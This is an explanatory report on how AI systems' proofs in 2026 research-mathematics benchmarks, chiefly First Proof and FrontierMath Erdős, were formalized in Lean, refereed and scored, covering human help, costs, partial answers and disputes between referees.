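Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems calls for problems whose statements mostly use Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. Problems 4, 6 and 9 nearly meet this condition. Most of the others needed objects that Mathlib did not have in February 2026, such as the quantum field theory measure in problem 1, the representations and conductors in problem 2, the G-spectra in problem 5, and the Lagrangian surfaces and Hamiltonian motions in problem 8. Someone would have had to build these definitions, and much of the theory around them, before starting on the proof.

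Some of the questions are also hard to state formally. In problem 5, the solver must supply both the definition and the theorem, so there is no fixed statement to prove. Problem 10 requires an efficient algorithm, so a formal version would need an agreed way to count operations. In problem 3, the "nontrivial" condition restricts the description of the chain, not the chain itself. If the formal statement required only a chain with the right stationary distribution, the Metropolis–Hastings chain that Williams dismissed would satisfy it.

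Problem 6 was a missed opportunity to use a proof assistant, because it is easy to state and people kept claiming better constants. On February 19, Althofer and Wolz posted a two-page argument by ChatGPT that raised the constant in OpenAI's proof from 1/256 to 1/20. Their confirmation came from a newer version of ChatGPT, but a Lean proof would have been much better evidence.

### What changed by late 2026

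AI systems now routinely translate long written proofs into Lean, so a proof's length is less of an obstacle than it was. Trail of Bits reports that by September, Anthropic had announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which aims to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, uses one agent to try to prove a statement and another to break it into lemmas when the first gets stuck.

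*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that also splits a proof into smaller claims. Before anyone works on them, the system must prove in Lean that together they imply the main result. This check would have exposed the weakness in several February proofs early. On problem 8, for example, the public models' plan would have failed the check until they added a claim that the smoothed corners and edges fit together.

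Checking that the Lean statement matches the original still takes judgment. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses one AI judge for this comparison and another to look for errors in the written proof. Lean can't make the comparison, so the result again depends partly on an AI reviewer.

OpenAI's release of papers on 372 open problems in October raised the same issue on a much larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are easy to check, such as a nine-line one about the Riemann zeta function that uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A formal statement of First Proof's problem 8 would need many new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning.

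FrontierMath Erdős avoids much of this difficulty by fixing the Lean statements in advance. The benchmark, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that an AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model can try each problem only once, and may spend up to $300 and three days on it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five systems tested, solved two problems (3%). By October 29, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

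Because the statement is already fixed, a system can't choose an easier reading, and no panel has to vote on whether a gap is minor. But the benchmark can include only questions that someone has stated in Lean. First Proof's organisers wanted problems from across current research, and this requirement would have excluded most of their February list.

### Which disputes formal proof would end

A complete Lean proof of the right statement would have ended the arguments about correctness. If OpenAI had required one before announcing its results, it would not have claimed problem 2. On problem 8, Aletheia would have had to supply the missing arguments, so the five-to-two vote would have been unnecessary.

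Requiring Lean proofs would have set a much stricter standard than the organisers did. Even the official solution to problem 1 would not pass as written, because it leaves some details to the literature. A failed formalization doesn't show that a proof is wrong, since Lean's library may lack something the proof needs. If the organisers had accepted only Lean proofs in February, the count would have been very low, even for systems that had found correct arguments.

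Formal proof would partly settle the argument about choosing among attempts. Once the statement is fixed, Lean can pick out a valid proof without an expert's help, so the number of attempts matters mainly for cost. Formal proof would not help with the dispute over the hint on problem 6, because the Lean file would be the same whether the model or a person at OpenAI had suggested the barrier method. FrontierMath Erdős covers human help in its rules for running the models, and Epoch AI publishes transcripts of some successful runs.

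Lean doesn't check originality or credit either. It would verify the models' answers to problem 10 whether or not they cited the 2016 paper that contains the main idea.

A formal proof can also be hard to read. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728, the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no previously known solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) attempts to explain that proof in ordinary mathematical language, because the Lean version "may not be readily digestible". ChatGPT wrote a large part of the explanation, and a person then checked it by hand.

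## How did the organisers grade the later rounds?

The organisers held two more rounds in 2026 and used human referees in both. Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams ran these rounds through a new nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation. According to Harvard FAS, the group had found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases could not tell how much of the work AI had done.

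### New rules for the second round

The biggest change was tighter control over human help. In February the participants ran their own systems, so outsiders had only OpenAI's account of what its staff had typed. For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves between May 28 and June 1. Each system received all ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organisers used a fresh cloud computer for each run, kept the logs, and described the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". A scaffold could still write many drafts, but it had to select the one to submit without human help.

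Every system also had to run on models that the public could use by May 28, and its developers had to let the organisers publish the code, logs and answers. Anyone with enough money can therefore repeat the test, which was impossible with OpenAI's internal model in February. But requiring public models also excluded the system with the highest February score. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage, reports that Google's Aletheia could not enter because it was not public, and that OpenAI was the only large technology company that took part. The organisers set this requirement because they wanted to inform the public about models that people could in principle use.

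To avoid ambiguous questions like February's problem 5, the organisers had an expert referee check each human solution for clarity and correctness before the test. The solutions could run to eight pages, up from five. The problems' authors also tried their questions on current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, under terms that stopped the companies from keeping the chats. None of those models solved any of the ten problems. Nobody tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later solved five, because it was not available on such terms.

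The authors also had to write down beforehand how new and how difficult they thought their arguments were. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of his own theorem on how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. Three systems solved it, but all adapted his earlier paper, which was a lesser achievement by the standard he had set in advance.

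### Blind refereeing

Thirty specialists graded the answers, most of them at a meeting at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to two or three referees. There were four possible ratings:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
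- **Major revisions:** the strategy is sound, but fixing a flaw in how the proof carries it out would take significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two ratings counted as a pass. The February dispute over problem 8 had been about where minor revisions end, so the organisers gave unsure referees a test. A revision was minor if a mathematician in the field could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly it was written or cited. This made passing easier than under the February definition, which had required scholarship as well as rigor.

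Acting as editors, the organisers then read the referees' reports and issued a single verdict on each answer.

The blinding did not fully hide the referees' identities. One referee complained that other papers were cited in a solution to Schwartz's problem but "mine is not." The organisers noted that readers could deduce who this was. The missing paper was Schwartz's, so he had evidently refereed answers to his own problem. He was well qualified to do so, and the solution still passed.

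Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. According to 王, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University thought the round was more tightly controlled than February's. Carnegie Mellon later hosted the grading for the third round.

### Why the best score was "six or seven"

The organisers published the results on June 10. Costs are for the whole run.

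| System | Team | Main model | Problems passed | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

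The pooled count was seven. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in geometry. Williams cautioned that the unsolved problems were not necessarily the hardest and may just have been further from the published literature.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right. The best system, ProofCouncil, is a scaffold in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it until a fresh critic accepts the result. Its answers to six problems passed, but it returned nothing for problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the scaffold was set to wait. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top rating on that problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had earned that rating on its own, and ProofCouncil, which used the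 same model, had done at least as well on every other problem.

*ProofCouncil*, the team's own account (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), claimed only six solutions and left problem 6 out of its analysis. But in October the organisers announced that ProofCouncil's new score of nine was two more than in the previous round, which makes the earlier score seven. The seventh solution is therefore a guess, since nobody has seen the proof.

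ChatGPT's own answer to problem 6 came from "a separate retry", according to a footnote in the organisers' report. The footnote doesn't give the reason, and ProofCouncil did not get a retry. If ChatGPT's first call also failed for technical reasons, a strict limit of one run per system would have left ChatGPT with four.

The Princeton team similarly complained that at least four of Momus's calls showed signs of a timeout or of processes interfering with one another, and that this had corrupted the runs. The organisers printed the complaint in their report and left the score at one. The ban on human intervention kept people from restarting a crashed program as well as from giving hints, so some of the scores partly measure how reliable the software was.

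The organisers did not limit how much a system could spend. The UCLA scaffold cost about 41 times as much as asking ChatGPT directly and solved the same five problems. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT did not, spending $712 on problem 3 and $313 on problem 5, and all three referees rated its proof of problem 5 essentially flawless. It also spent $951 on a failed attempt at problem 4.

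### Where the referees still disagreed

The votes appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). For 38 of the 39 answers, the referees agreed on whether the answer should pass, even if they chose different ratings. The exception was UCLA's answer to problem 7.

Problem 7 describes a space assembled from drawings that pair up the letters of a word, and asks whether such a space can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems found counterexamples showing that it can't. Two of the referees for UCLA's proof recommended minor revisions, and the third recommended major revisions. They found the proof far too long, and it repeatedly used "admissible" without defining it. They took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the argument was correct.

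Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that this was the only answer whose referees agreed it "would not meet publication standards" even though its arguments were correct. They passed it with minor revisions, following their rule that a correct proof could not fail for bad writing alone. Under February's minor-revisions standard it would probably have failed, leaving UCLA with a score of four.

The editors also had some discretion within the passing grades. OpenAI's and Princeton's answers to problem 7 received the same votes, one for essentially flawless and two for minor revisions. The editors rated OpenAI's answer essentially flawless but asked for minor revisions to Princeton's.

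The referees argued for longer over ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which Sam Payne and Jidong Wang wrote. The problem is about matroids, which are abstract versions of the way vectors depend on one another. It starts with a symmetry that reverses the order of certain objects attached to a matroid, and asks whether the symmetry extends to a larger collection, which it does. Payne and Wang had divided the work into recognising that the symmetry extends, constructing the larger symmetry, and proving that the construction always gives an object of the right kind. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of managing the third.

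ProofCouncil's gap seems to have been at the third step. The proof presented it as a known fact that a formula always gives objects with the required structure. One of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work.

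The four ratings did not clearly cover this situation. If the statement is true, the strategy works and the proof needs major revisions, but as long as nobody can prove it, the strategy is "not clearly salvageable". Two referees voted for major revisions and one for rejection, and the editors rejected the answer. The answer would have failed under either rating, so the disagreement did not affect the score.

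ProofCouncil's AI critic had accepted this proof. Schmitt and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 Pro review it, and the model recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions when given the human solution, and when given the referees' reports, it agreed with them that the central statement had no proof. A user with an unsolved problem would have no human solution or referees' reports to give the model.

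The critic also rejected every draft of ProofCouncil's answer to problem 3, although all three referees passed the answer. In that problem, several weights add up to 1, and each is chosen independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the chosen weights add up to p or more with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.4 fails with three weights of 1/3, because at least two must be chosen to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

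ProofCouncil showed that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the inequality holds for p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and for 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on. That leaves most values below 1/3 undecided. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and thought that reaching 1/3 would be very hard. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer because its partial results were correct and new. The critic may have rejected it because it did not fully answer the question.

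Partial answers also affect later counts. In September, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reported that its system, Ansatz, had scored 10 out of 10 on the same problems. Ansatz fully solved eight within the first time limit and a ninth in a longer run after an operator intervened. The tenth answer counted as correct was a partial answer to problem 3. The operator's intervention again left the amount of human help open to dispute, and the use of AI models to check the answers did the same for the grading.

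*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a study of AI proof checkers, excluded borderline answers to get a reliable answer key. It kept an answer only if all its referees had rated it essentially flawless or all had wanted it substantially revised. Just three of the 17 passing answers had top ratings from all their referees.

### Separate scores and negative marks in the third round

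The organisers tested five systems between October 2 and 5, again with 24 hours each and no human input. The human solutions could now be up to 12 pages long. About 30 experts met at Carnegie Mellon on October 8 and 9 to review the answers double blind. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes.

In both earlier rounds, some answers counted as solved although they failed to credit their main source. With the separate scores, such a proof can now get full marks for correctness and a low mark for attribution.

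Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. In its October statement, First Proof (2026) explained that the negative scores were meant to encourage giving no answer rather than a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In February, by contrast, the five attempts that OpenAI did not stand behind did not lower its count.

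| System | Developer | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The pooled count was ten, since at least one system solved each problem.

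Siege left five problems blank and got three of its five submitted answers right. It gets no credit for holding back in the headline counts, where a blank and a wrong answer both add nothing. On that count, a system with four right answers and six wrong ones would beat a system with three right, two wrong and five blank. If a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and a blank 0, the first system would score −2 and the second 1. The second system is probably more useful to a mathematician who has to read the proofs.

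Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. If the organisers had still required proper scholarship for a solution, as they did in February, GPT-6 Astra could have scored at most four instead of seven, and ProofCouncil at most seven instead of nine. The writing was also weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition.

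### Money and fairness

GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, so ProofCouncil's two extra correct answers cost about $926 each. The organisers worried that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research. First Proof's scores compare whole systems that spent very different amounts, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős benchmark gives every model the same budget. The First Proof systems also differed in access to information, since only GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search turned on.

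Spending more did not always produce better answers. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), cost about $2,000, and every answer it gave had major errors. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which dates from December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems lag in research mathematics by much more than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general tests. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one system, because Humanize's scaffold may also have contributed to the errors. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

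The organisers had no funding in February, but have since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems they test. To address the possible conflict of interest, they published the referees' reports and did not use the donations to pay the editors or the foundation's directors. The second round's problem authors also had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September. Blind refereeing also helps guard against bias, but the editors, who issued the second round's final verdicts, knew which system had written each answer.

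### Why the new scores can't be applied to February

The organisers chose new problems for each of the three rounds, partly by discarding questions that current models could answer, so the problems probably became harder for AI as the models improved. The page limit for the human proofs also rose from five to eight and then twelve. A rise from six to nine solved problems between rounds therefore doesn't mean that a system would have solved three more of the February problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on the UCLA entry, advises against combining even the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

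Aletheia and OpenAI's internal model, which were both used in February, did not take part in the later rounds. Participants in those rounds had 24 hours, compared with eight days in February.

Even the February experts' votes can't be converted to the third round's scale, because the experts were not asked for a number. Five of them accepted Aletheia's proof of problem 8 and two considered it incomplete. If the five had given it 1 and the other two 0, the proof would average 0.71 and pass. If the two had given it −1, it would average 0.43 and fail.

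The organisers could ask new referees to grade the February proofs under the later rules. That might settle whether the proofs are correct, but it would not show how much OpenAI's staff helped, because the referees would still lack complete transcripts.
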